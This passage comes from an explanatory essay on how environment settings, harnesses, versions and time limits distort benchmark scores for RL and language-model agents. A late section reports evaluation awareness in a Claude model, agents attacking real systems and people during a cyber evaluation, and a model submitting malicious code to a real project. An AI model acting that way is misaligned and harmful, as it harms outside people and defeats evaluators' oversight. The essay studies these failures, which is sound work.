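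NetHack takes the time, date and phase of the moon from the computer's clock, and all three affect play, according to NetHack Wiki's *Time*. The game divides the lunar month into eight phases of three or four days each. It checks the date only when a player starts a game or restores a saved game, so a game that begins under a full moon keeps the full-moon effects until the player saves and restores it.

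A full moon makes the player slightly luckier, so the game should have become a little easier. The agent probably did worse because it had not learned to play under these conditions. The game also announces the full moon in an opening message, which may have been unfamiliar input. Either way, the cause lay outside the code and the installed packages, so restoring them didn't help.

The moon counts as full on about one day in eight. If no other phase affected the agent, its average over a whole month would be about 7/8 × 5,000 + 1/8 × 3,000 = 4,750 points. An evaluation on a single day would give 3,000 if the moon was full and 5,000 otherwise. Running more games that day would make the average more precise but wouldn't reveal the moon's effect, because every game would be played under the same phase.

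*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard interface for agents, requires researchers to report the character, the game options, the allowed actions, any hard-coded action sequences and the number of training seeds, but not the date of the test. Two researchers could follow all these rules, use the same agent and still report scores 40% apart because one ran the test two weeks after the other.

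### What NetHack agents can see

The NetHack Learning Environment leaves the rules of the game unchanged, but its interface strongly affects how hard the game is for an agent. The interface has 93 actions (77 commands and 16 movements), according to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026). Many of the commands open a menu or require further input, and agents often can't see the text they need to respond.

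To throw an object in NetHack, for example, the player presses "t", and the game shows a list of letters such as "abh", each of which stands for an item in the player's inventory. The agent has to match the letters to the items before it can choose one. In 2026, *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (ICLR Blogposts) argued that problems like this put much of the game out of reach for existing agents. Some agents can't tell whether a menu is open, so an action meant for the game can accidentally select a menu item.

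The post proposes several changes to the wrapper around the game:

- Convert messages into words from a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common ones, in place of single characters.
- Show the contents of open menus and let the agent choose "option 1" or "option 2" without having to find the right letter.
- Show the inventory at all times.
- Look up the character's race, role and alignment at the start and keep them visible.

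The changes to menus and the inventory worked on small test levels. In one, the agent had to pick up the right gem from a pile of two. In another, it started with a ring that protected it from either fire or cold and had to choose which enemies to fight. On the full game, a PPO agent with all the changes did better than one without them, though the post describes the gain as "modest". Poor access to information therefore explains only part of why agents trained with this method do badly at NetHack.

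These changes affect the observations and available actions (Ω, *O* and *A*) but not the dungeon or its monsters. They can also put earlier agents at a disadvantage in a comparison, since an agent that receives its inventory as a list has an easier task than one that has to open a menu to read it.

The post also measures progress differently, by counting how many new dungeon squares the agent sees, which encourages it to explore. NetHack's own score rewards killing monsters, which keep appearing, so an agent can do well by staying on the easy early levels. An agent that maximised this score would never finish the game. The post's improvement is in new squares seen, so it can't be compared with the 2,000 points that Cupiał and Wołczyk's agent lost under the full moon.

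## What this means for claims about capability and safety

People usually use a score in Asterix or Ant as evidence that an agent can do something, that one learning method is better than another, or that a robot trained this way would be safe. But the score estimates *J*(*π*, *M*), the expected reward of one policy *π* in one decision process *M*. The claim that agent A can do task T covers a family of decision processes, just as the claim that a person can drive covers driving a different car on a wet road. The claim that A is safe covers a larger family, including situations that nobody has thought of testing.

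The inference from score to claim can fail in three ways, and each takes a different experiment to detect.

| Failure | Experiment that reveals it | Example | Claim it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score does not reproduce | Repeat the same method in what should be the same environment | PPO in Atlantis scored 2,088,141 under Gym's default time limit and 848,218 under a 30-minute limit | "A scores *x* in E" |
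| The ranking reverses | Run two methods in both environments | In Asterix, the Brute beat DQN without sticky actions and lost with them | "A is better than B" |
| The behaviour does not carry over | Run one trained agent, unchanged, in two slightly different environments | Go-Explore's finished networks lost 45% and 85% of their scores under sticky actions | "A can do T" |

A score can be reproducible without showing capability, and it can depend on the environment's settings even when the capability is real. The Brute's score in deterministic Asterix reproduces well, but it isn't evidence that the Brute can play Asterix. PPO's Atlantis score falls by more than half under the shorter time limit, but the agent can clearly defend Atlantis under either limit.

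Most experiments described so far retrained the agents after changing the environment. Retraining shows whether a learning method copes with the new conditions, which is what a researcher choosing between methods needs to know. But it reveals little about how an already trained agent would cope. Testing that requires running the same trained network in both environments, as happened by accident when a NetHack agent was run during a full moon. Anyone who plans to deploy a trained robot needs this second kind of test.

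Whether an agent is "superhuman" also depends on which human it is compared with. In Breakout, Rainbow beats DeepMind's games tester but falls far short of the world record.

### A million points in Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari agents with a simple evolution strategy. Their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each play one game, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its cubes, agents trained this way found two odd ways to score.

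In one Qbert strategy, the agent stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, and the agent earns enough points for the kill to regain the lost life and repeat the process. A score earned this way is within the rules, but it is poor evidence that the agent can complete levels.

The other way exploits a bug. The agent completes the first level and then hops around, seemingly at random. The game doesn't advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the agent quickly gains close to a million points before the experimenters' limit of 25,000 steps ends the episode. A longer limit might well have produced a higher score.

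The trick did not work reliably even from other starts of the same game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the network in 30 games, starting each with up to 30 "do nothing" actions, and 22 of the games ended with a low score. The best training run averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, consistent with eight games near a million and 22 low ones. The other two runs of the same algorithm averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Someone who saw only the best run's average might wrongly conclude that the agent usually plays Q\*bert extremely well.

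Chrabaszcz and colleagues call the Q\*bert fault an "in-game bug" but don't know its cause. The agent played an Atari 2600 port of the arcade game on an emulator. The blinking platforms suggest that the fault isn't only in the ALE's score-reading code, which can't change the picture, so it probably involves the port or the emulator. Playing the same inputs on a real console would help to separate the two, and a test on the arcade machine could show whether the port inherited the fault.

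Some claims about the agent's score depend on whether the emulator or the port is at fault. If the emulator is at fault, the score doesn't measure performance on the game as Atari owners knew it, and a new release of the emulator could remove the points. If the port is at fault, the score is a real achievement in the 1980s game. In either case, the score isn't evidence of skill at finishing levels.

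### Safety as a limit on cost

In Q\*bert the unwanted behaviour was harmless. Researchers who study safety need to measure harm separately from success, and many do so with constrained tasks. Besides the reward *r*, the environment returns a cost *c* at every step. The agent has to

maximise E[*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*_T] while keeping E[*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*_T] ≤ *d*,

where E is the average over episodes and *d* is a limit that a person chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this form over a single reward with a penalty for accidents. A designer who sets the penalty too low gets an unsafe agent, one who sets it too high may get an agent that learns nothing, and there is no way to work out the right value beforehand.

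Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, to measure progress on tasks that an agent must complete safely. It runs on MuJoCo and uses the Gym interface. A simulated robot (a point, a car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the agent receives a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction. Safety Gym rearranges the objects at the start of every episode so that an agent can't succeed by memorising one route, a weakness that Ray and colleagues saw in the Atari and MuJoCo benchmarks.

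The table shows averages over the suite's 18 constrained environments, with three random seeds each. Every measure is normalized so that ordinary PPO, which received no information about costs, scores 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
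| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods subtract *λ* times the excess cost from the objective, raising *λ* while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. They came close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO, which was designed specifically for constraints, did surprisingly badly at keeping to the limit. TRPO ranks first by return but last by cost above the limit, so which algorithm is best depends on the measure used.

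Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that respects it. This rule is reasonable for safety, but it makes rankings sensitive to small changes in the environment. Suppose the limit is 25, agent A earns 20 points at a cost of 24, and agent B earns 10 points at a cost of 10. Both respect the limit, so A ranks higher because it earns more. If a new physics release adds 2 to each agent's cost, A exceeds the limit and ranks below B, although an ordinary score would barely change.

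Several details of the cost function can produce shifts of this size or larger:

- The length of a step. A robot that takes 0.4 seconds to cross a dangerous area pays 20 if steps last 0.02 seconds and 10 if they last 0.04 seconds. With a limit of 15 and one crossing per episode, the same drive is unsafe in one version and safe in the other. (If the time limit stays at the same number of steps, the episode also becomes longer, and extra crossings may cancel the saving.)
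- The way costs combine. Safety Gym can add up the costs of different objects or report only whether any cost occurred. A robot that hits a vase inside a dangerous area pays 2 under one setting and 1 under the other. The benchmark tasks use the second.
- The average. An agent that does no harm in nine episodes and runs up a cost of 200 in the tenth averages 20, which satisfies a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues mention alternatives, such as a limit on the probability of a high cost or on the average of the worst cases.

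"Safe" can also describe the finished agent or the way it learned. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare the return and cost of the final policy. The last column of the table instead gives the total number of accidents during training. Those accidents matter little if the agent learns in a simulator, but they matter a lot if it learns on a real road, even if the final policy is good.

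*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Bullet Safety Gym as a variant of Safety Gym that runs on another physics engine, PyBullet, and adds robots and tasks. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later presented *Safety-Gymnasium*, which they describe as a unified benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Its name is similar to Safety Gym's, but readers can't assume that its costs are on the same scale. A fair comparison between any two of these suites would run the same agents in both, with matching step lengths, cost rules and limits. Normalised results need extra care because in Safety Gym they are fractions of one PPO implementation's results in one version of each environment.

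Even a perfect result in Safety Gym would support only the modest claim that a method can learn to respect a limit that a programmer has written down as a cost function. The limit may not cover everything that could hurt somebody, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that a badly designed cost function could still produce an unsafe agent. They also say that practical problems in robotics inspired the tasks, which are not exact simulations of those problems.

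### What a language model may remember

A language-model agent consists of a model and a program that passes it observations and carries out its actions. The agent's score depends on that program, much as DQN's score depends on environment wrappers.

The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Human testers can solve every game. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two setups. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and running costs at different levels of reasoning effort.

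| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Both setups use the same games but differ in how much of its own past the model can use. Frame stacking similarly changes how much of its past an Atari agent can use. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to redo it, which probably explains why the lower-scoring runs also cost more.

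The table also shows that one setting can determine how much another matters. In the standard setup, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points. With the adapter, it adds almost nothing, partly because there is little room above 98%. Astra still scores 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort is switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A researcher who tested only with the adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters in these games.

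The gap between the adapted and standard setups remained in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The previous version of Astra scored 99.9% and 62.7%, so the standard scores suggest an improvement that the adapted scores barely show.

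Changing the setup can also reverse a ranking. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-6.2 leads with 100%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. On the standard setup, Fable leads with 79% (from another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) against Astra's 70.3%. Fable's 97.72% presumably comes from a setup adapted to Anthropic's models, in which case the two top scores come from different programs as well as different models. The 2.3-point gap near the maximum is also weaker evidence than the 8.7-point gap on the standard setup, where neither model is close to the maximum.

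An earlier reported reversal was less convincing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled its score on the public tasks. With these settings Sol reached 38.3%, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it had overtaken Opus 5, while noting that OpenAI had not used the official setup. But this compares Sol in a favourable setup with Opus 5 in the standard one. Showing that the ranking had reversed would have required testing Opus 5 with comparable help.

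There are good arguments for both setups. Using the same setup for every model shows what each can do without special help. Using each provider's own settings is closer to what customers get, since OpenAI's own software retains the model's reasoning. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said that different settings for different providers raise "a potential parity issue", but accepted them provided that the settings and the cost are clearly reported. This seems right for the claim "Astra can solve these games", since the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and doesn't contain solutions. The claim "Astra is better than Fable" needs to include the setup.

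Much of the public discussion left out the difference in setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, although one score came from the adapter and the other from the standard setup. The comparison suggests a gain of about 92 points, but the gain on the standard setup was 55.

### Slow machines and repaired tasks

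Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to complete by typing commands on a computer, so the computer's speed and memory can affect whether an attempt succeeds. If a correct program needs more memory than the test machine allows, the system stops it and the agent gets no credit.

Snorkel AI, a company that works on data and evaluation, describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks for version 2.1. In some, valid solutions couldn't finish because the machine had too little time or capacity. In others, outside software had changed since the task was written, or the instructions didn't match the tests. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved, so at least some of the tasks that had looked too hard for every model may have been faulty.

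For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, the maintainers used a method from *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. According to the maintainers, every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models never or rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still reached it sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. As in Atari, a limit affects only the agents that reach it, so a shorter one would probably have lowered Sonnet's score more than Opus's, and a reader could have mistaken slowness for inability.

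The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every current model solved them every time. Removing such tasks lowers scores even though the models haven't changed. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, removing two that it always solves lowers its score from 60% to 59.2% (58 of 98). The maintainers therefore require new runs for version 4.0.

The program that connects the model to the computer matters too, which is why Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and program. On version 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.5% with Terminus 2, the benchmark's own program. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. That puts Fable ahead of GPT-5.5 with one program and behind it with the other, but each score has a margin of error of more than two points, so the results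 don't establish either order.

Chance alone can move scores by similar amounts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, using three models and two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools). Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run selected, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with deliberate randomness in the model's word choice turned off. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of more than √2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 points, so an improvement of two or three points based on one run of each agent may be due to chance.

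OSWorld, a test of agents that operate ordinary desktop programs, had a version problem like Gym's. In July 2025 its developers fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty, renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified and published new results. On the *OSWorld* website, they ask users of the latest version to compare their scores with those results. But XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) mentions that the tasks and code stayed at the same web addresses, so anyone who downloaded "OSWorld" before and after that month could get different tasks. If scores are higher after the change than before it, the repairs may account for part of the rise.

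OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, is a different test from the original OSWorld, so scores on the two are not comparable. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Each task has many checkpoints, and the leaderboard gives both the share of tasks that an agent completes in full and the average share of checkpoints it passes. An agent that passes nine of ten equally weighted checkpoints in every task scores 0% on the first measure and 90% on the second.

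### Differences too large for the setup to explain

Benchmark results still have value, because large differences often survive a change of setup. ARC-AGI-3 provides an example, though it also gives reason for caution.

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 points |
| Reasoning retained, conversations condensed | 38.3% | 99.9% | 61.6 points |

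The comparison in the second row is approximate, because OpenAI tested Sol on the public tasks with its own program and ARC Prize tested Astra on tasks it does not publish. Still, Astra is more than 50 points ahead in both rows, so it is clearly better at these games, although the size of the gap depends on the setup.

The increase over a slightly longer period was even larger. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize revised its official prompt between those tests and Astra's, so the prompt may account for part of the increase to 62.7%. To account for all of it, the new prompt would have to raise GPT-5.5's score by 62 points, whereas the whole adapter raised Astra's by 37.

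The same reasoning applies to simulated robots, since Ant's missing contact cost can change a score by at most 42 points. Readers can compare a reported improvement with the largest effect that a known software difference has produced. This comparison fails when the improvement is small, when the software also differs in an unknown way, or when the agent relies on a particular feature of the environment, as the Brute did.

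A large difference in scores doesn't show how far an ability extends, either. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra's results are impressive, but calls the robustness of its ability to model unfamiliar games the key open question. He also expects many problems in open-ended real tasks. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this concern because its games are new to the agent. But it can't show how the agent would perform on open-ended real tasks, since all its tasks are small, turn-based games with definite solutions.

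A large difference in results is less reassuring for safety claims than for capability claims. An average over a few hundred tasks can support a capability claim, which usually concerns what an agent does most of the time. But safety claims often concern something that should almost never happen, so an environment detail that affects one case in a hundred can overturn them.

### Tests that the model recognises

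For a language model, one environment detail that can affect behavior is whether the situation looks like a test. Signs of a test are part of the model's observation, so its policy can depend on them. A model that behaves well whenever it detects these signs could pass every evaluation and still behave differently in use.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

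If an evaluator runs 1,000 such cases and sees no bad behaviour, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. This uses the usual 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* for *n* independent cases with no failures. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the cases, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The limit for that behaviour is about 7.5%, which is 25 times higher.

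This calculation assumes the worst case, in which suspicion always changes the model's behaviour. But a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that it behaved well only because it suspected a test. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the remaining 40 cases without writing this down. To measure the effect of suspicion, evaluators would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping everything else the same, much as Machado and colleagues switched sticky actions on and off.

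Making a test more realistic can also make it dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real systems and people outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced monitoring during the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These precautions are sensible, but a more restricted environment may be less like the one an attacker would use and easier for a model to recognise as a test.

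The institute later replayed one such incident, from a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that changing one detail of the environment, by telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, did not lower its rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower rate could come from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests.

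## Reporting standards and how far they are followed

Readers can allow for a difference between two environments only if they know about it. Since 2016, researchers have proposed several standards for what experiments should hold fixed and what papers should report. This section tests each standard against three faults described earlier: the MuJoCo release that set Ant's contact forces to zero, the wrapper that skips Atari frames a second time, and the time limits that differed between Gym and Gymnasium.

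### Version numbers, protocols and shared settings

The simplest standard is the version-number rule that Brockman and colleagues set for Gym in 2016, under which a short suffix identifies the whole specification. The rule works when the environment's own code changes, but it failed for Ant-v2 because the change was in a dependency, the physics engine. The version number also doesn't cover wrappers that users add, so readers can't detect a double frame skip from it. The rule covers changes to the default time limit but not limits that users set.

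In 2017 Machado and colleagues went further and fixed most of an Atari experiment. Besides the rules already described (a stickiness of 25%, episodes that end only at game over, all 18 actions, and training measured in frames), their protocol asks researchers to

- let the last training episode finish;
- tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which a person chooses before training) on some games and test on others;
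- report the average score of the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

The rule on scores was meant to replace the common practice of reporting the best version of an agent found during training. In Centipede, Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early and then collapsed, while DQN peaked much lower but was more stable. A table of best scores would hide the collapse and overstate every agent's performance. If an agent's true score stays at 100 and its measured scores have a standard deviation of 10, the best of 20 evaluations averages about 119.

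Counting skipped frames reveals a double skip only if the count comes from the emulator. Time limits can also differ between papers that follow the whole protocol, because Machado and colleagues stopped games after five minutes and most later work allows 30. (SABER later made the limit part of the standard.)

*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) supplied code along with the rules. The library runs four agents with the same defaults, which combine Machado and colleagues' environment settings with Rainbow's learning settings. One file holds every setting of an experiment. The library departs from the protocol only in keeping the reduced action list, because Gym's interface supplied it.

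In the original papers, all four agents trained without sticky actions, and training episodes ended when the agent lost a life. Under those settings, C51 led by a large margin in Seaquest, and Rainbow beat IQN. Under the shared settings, IQN seemed to lead from early in training. The order in Space Invaders stayed the same. The shared settings also changed the exploration schedule and other parts of the learning method, so the environment may not be the only cause of the reversal in Seaquest.

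Castro and colleagues trained each agent five times on each of 60 games, for 1,200 runs in all, and published the logs and trained networks. Other researchers can test their own installation by rerunning DQN and comparing the result with the published curve. A large mismatch points to a fault even if nobody knows what it is, which a written rule can't do. Small faults will go unnoticed, because with only five runs per game, chance alone can produce sizeable differences.

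### Checklists and confidence intervals

In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist and its results. Authors stated whether their paper included, among other things, a link to the code "with specification of all dependencies", a link to the simulation environment, the exact number of evaluation runs and a description of the computers used.

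A full list of dependencies would have included MuJoCo 2.0, but the wording doesn't mention release numbers, and a link to an environment may lead to its current code rather than the version the authors ran. The conference's code policy that year also accepted programs that relied on commercial simulators, as long as the authors explained what they had left out. MuJoCo was not yet open source, so authors could comply without releasing the component that had broken Ant.

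Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, dealt with a different problem, the uncertainty that comes from having only a few training runs. They recommend reporting an interval around the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of all scores. A computer calculates the interval as follows:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there are in the experiment, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
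2. Pool the normalised scores from all games, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

The interval shows how much a result could change with new runs in the same environment. It doesn't cover a change of environment. The gap between two papers' scores is

gap = difference between algorithms + difference between environments + chance,

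and more runs shrink only the part due to chance. With a thousand runs on each side, PPO's Atlantis scores under Gym's default time limit and the 30-minute limit would probably still be more than a million points apart.

Agarwal and colleagues show that a change in scoring rules can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On Atari 100k, an agent named CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's figures came from a protocol based on maximum scores. When they scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's reported one. Their own tests, with 100 runs of each agent, strongly suggest that DER is better.

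### Unreported wrappers and the full decision process

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) wrote *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a long guide to designing experiments. Much of it concerns statistics, but they also warn that short time limits can skew results. Their example is Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to climb a hill and loses a point for every step it takes. Early versions had no limit, and an agent's first episode often took a few thousand steps. Gym introduced a limit of 200 steps. An agent that would have needed 3,000 steps then loses 200 points instead of 3,000, so poor runs look much better and different runs look more alike.

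The guide also includes a case study of an incomplete report. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2018 comparison of two algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and DDPG, on HalfCheetah. They used 30 runs instead of the original five.

- Following the paper alone, they got a lower average for SAC than the published one.
- The code contained an option that the paper didn't mention, a phase of 10,000 random steps at the start of training. With this phase, SAC's average closely matched the published result.
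- They found two different Gym wrappers in the code that the original authors had apparently used, and couldn't tell which one had served for DDPG. One of them seemed to treat timeouts as terminations, the error that Pardo and colleagues had analysed. DDPG's results differed between the two.
- With better settings for DDPG, and no random phase for either algorithm, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

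A wrapper may therefore have disadvantaged the losing algorithm, although nobody can confirm this from the published record. The better settings for DDPG also mattered, so the wrapper can't be the only reason that algorithm lost.

Castro (2025) makes the most direct demand, which is that papers state how their code corresponds to each part of the decision process. Castro also recommends reporting the discount factors used in training and evaluation, justifying the length of the experiment, tuning and testing on different games, analysing games individually, and choosing well-understood benchmarks. As practical steps, Castro suggests releasing the code, naming the library versions and listing all hyperparameters.

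It is easy to link to code without specifying its version. Castro's table of ALE defaults, for example, cites a file on the project's main branch, whose contents can change at any time. A link to a commit, a saved state of the code with a permanent identifier, would always lead to the same version of the file.

The table shows whether each standard would have exposed the three faults.

| Standard | MuJoCo zeroes Ant's contact forces | Wrapper skips frames twice | Time limits differ |
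|---|---|---|---|
| Version numbers (Brockman and colleagues) | No | No | Only if a default changes |
| Atari protocol (Machado and colleagues) | Covers only Atari | If the emulator counts the frames | No |
| Shared code and baselines (Castro and colleagues) | Covers only Atari | Probably, if someone reruns a baseline | In games that reach the limit |
| Checklist (Pineau and colleagues) | If authors give the engine's release | If someone reads the code | If someone reads the code |
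| Intervals (Agarwal and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Experiment guide (Patterson and colleagues) | Only through a general warning | Only through a general warning | Yes |
| Full decision process (Castro) | Yes, through library versions | Only if the author knows | Yes |

The double frame skip is the hardest error to expose through reporting, because an author who mistakenly believes the skip is 4 will report it as 4. Measuring the skip would reveal the error. The ALE returns a running frame number with each step, so 100 decisions should raise it by 400, and a rise of 1,600 means the skip is being applied twice. Similarly, printing Ant's observations would have shown the 84 zeros.

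### What papers actually report

No survey seems to count how many reinforcement learning papers state their environment's version, engine and wrappers. The nearest evidence comes from the NeurIPS checklist, which covers all of machine learning. In 2019, authors provided code with about 40% of submissions and with 74.4% of the final versions of accepted papers, up from less than half of final versions the year before. But authors marked error bars as not applicable in 36% of submissions, and only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Pineau and colleagues concluded they had no firm evidence that the conference's reproducibility programme improved papers.

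They also cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers, which succeeded for 85% of the papers whose authors helped and 4% of those whose authors didn't reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but a gap this large suggests that many papers leave out information needed to reproduce them.

The statistical advice has spread further. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) calls Agarwal and colleagues' interval one of the most popular measures of uncertainty, but criticises how people use it. The interval narrows as runs are added, even though the spread between runs stays the same. In one of the paper's tasks, about 30% of PPO runs failed, which an interval around an average does not show. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends such intervals and calls a result from a single seed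 "an anecdote". Its list of reasons why results vary includes GPU behaviour but not the environment version.

Descriptions of environments vary widely between recent papers, and sometimes within one. The FlashSAC paper by Kim and colleagues lists 64 tasks in an appendix on environments.

| Simulator | Tasks | Software named in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| IsaacLab | 12 | Release 2.1.0 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 4 | Release 0.0.5 |
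| ManiSkill | 6 | Commit aad75f2 |
| Genesis | 3 | Release 0.3.13, with adapted source code |
| Gym's MuJoCo tasks | 5 | "v4" |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 10 | No release |
| HumanoidBench | 14 | No release |
| MyoSuite | 10 | No release |

The appendix identifies a release or commit for 25 of the 64 tasks, or 39%. For the Gym tasks, readers can also infer that contact forces were off in Ant-v4, because the appendix gives its observation as 27 numbers. The appendix doesn't name the MuJoCo release. The scores are normalised by those of another algorithm, TD7, so they also depend on the software used to produce TD7's results.

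Tanaka and Mahmood state a limit of 1,000 steps for all 59 of their control tasks. Eleven of these are Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks, apparently the full set, which would include Pusher. Pusher's default limit is 100 steps, so either they lengthened its episodes or the stated limit is wrong for that task. In the Atari papers discussed earlier, Pham and colleagues disclose their double frame skip, and AtariBench lists each of its settings.

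These papers are too few to support a percentage for the field, and some are about evaluation itself, so their authors probably took more care than most. Still, they suggest that authors now record software versions for simulators they consider new or unstable, but omit them for older benchmarks, where version changes have caused well-documented problems.

### Language-model agents

Evaluators of language-model agents have adopted stronger technical controls, including container images, which store a fixed copy of an operating system, its libraries and the files a task needs. Pineau and colleagues had suggested such tools in 2020. Terminal-Bench runs each task in a container, so an ordinary library update can't change a task between two tests.

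A container would have kept Ant on MuJoCo 1.5, but it takes the time from the host computer, so a full moon would still have changed NetHack. The host's memory and speed also matter, as does any outside software that a task downloads. The owner of a container image can attach the same name to new contents, but a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, identifies one image permanently.

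Evaluators also version whole sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers require new runs for version 4.0, and OSWorld's developers published new results after their repairs. These reruns are easier than those in reinforcement learning because nobody has to retrain the model, but they can still be expensive. ARC Prize has had bills of up to $48,000 for a single setting. Although anyone can train DQN again, a hosted model can't be tested on a new version once the company withdraws it.

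### The costs of a common standard

In reinforcement learning, the main burden is computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. Retraining three older agents after a revision would therefore take over 3,000 days. Machado and colleagues saw the computing time required as one reason why researchers compare scores from mismatched protocols. Their intermediate scores help, since a comparison at 10 million frames needs only 5% of the computing of a full one. However, Patterson and colleagues point out that shorter Atari experiments can produce very different rankings of algorithms, so a short comparison may not show which algorithm would do better in a full one.

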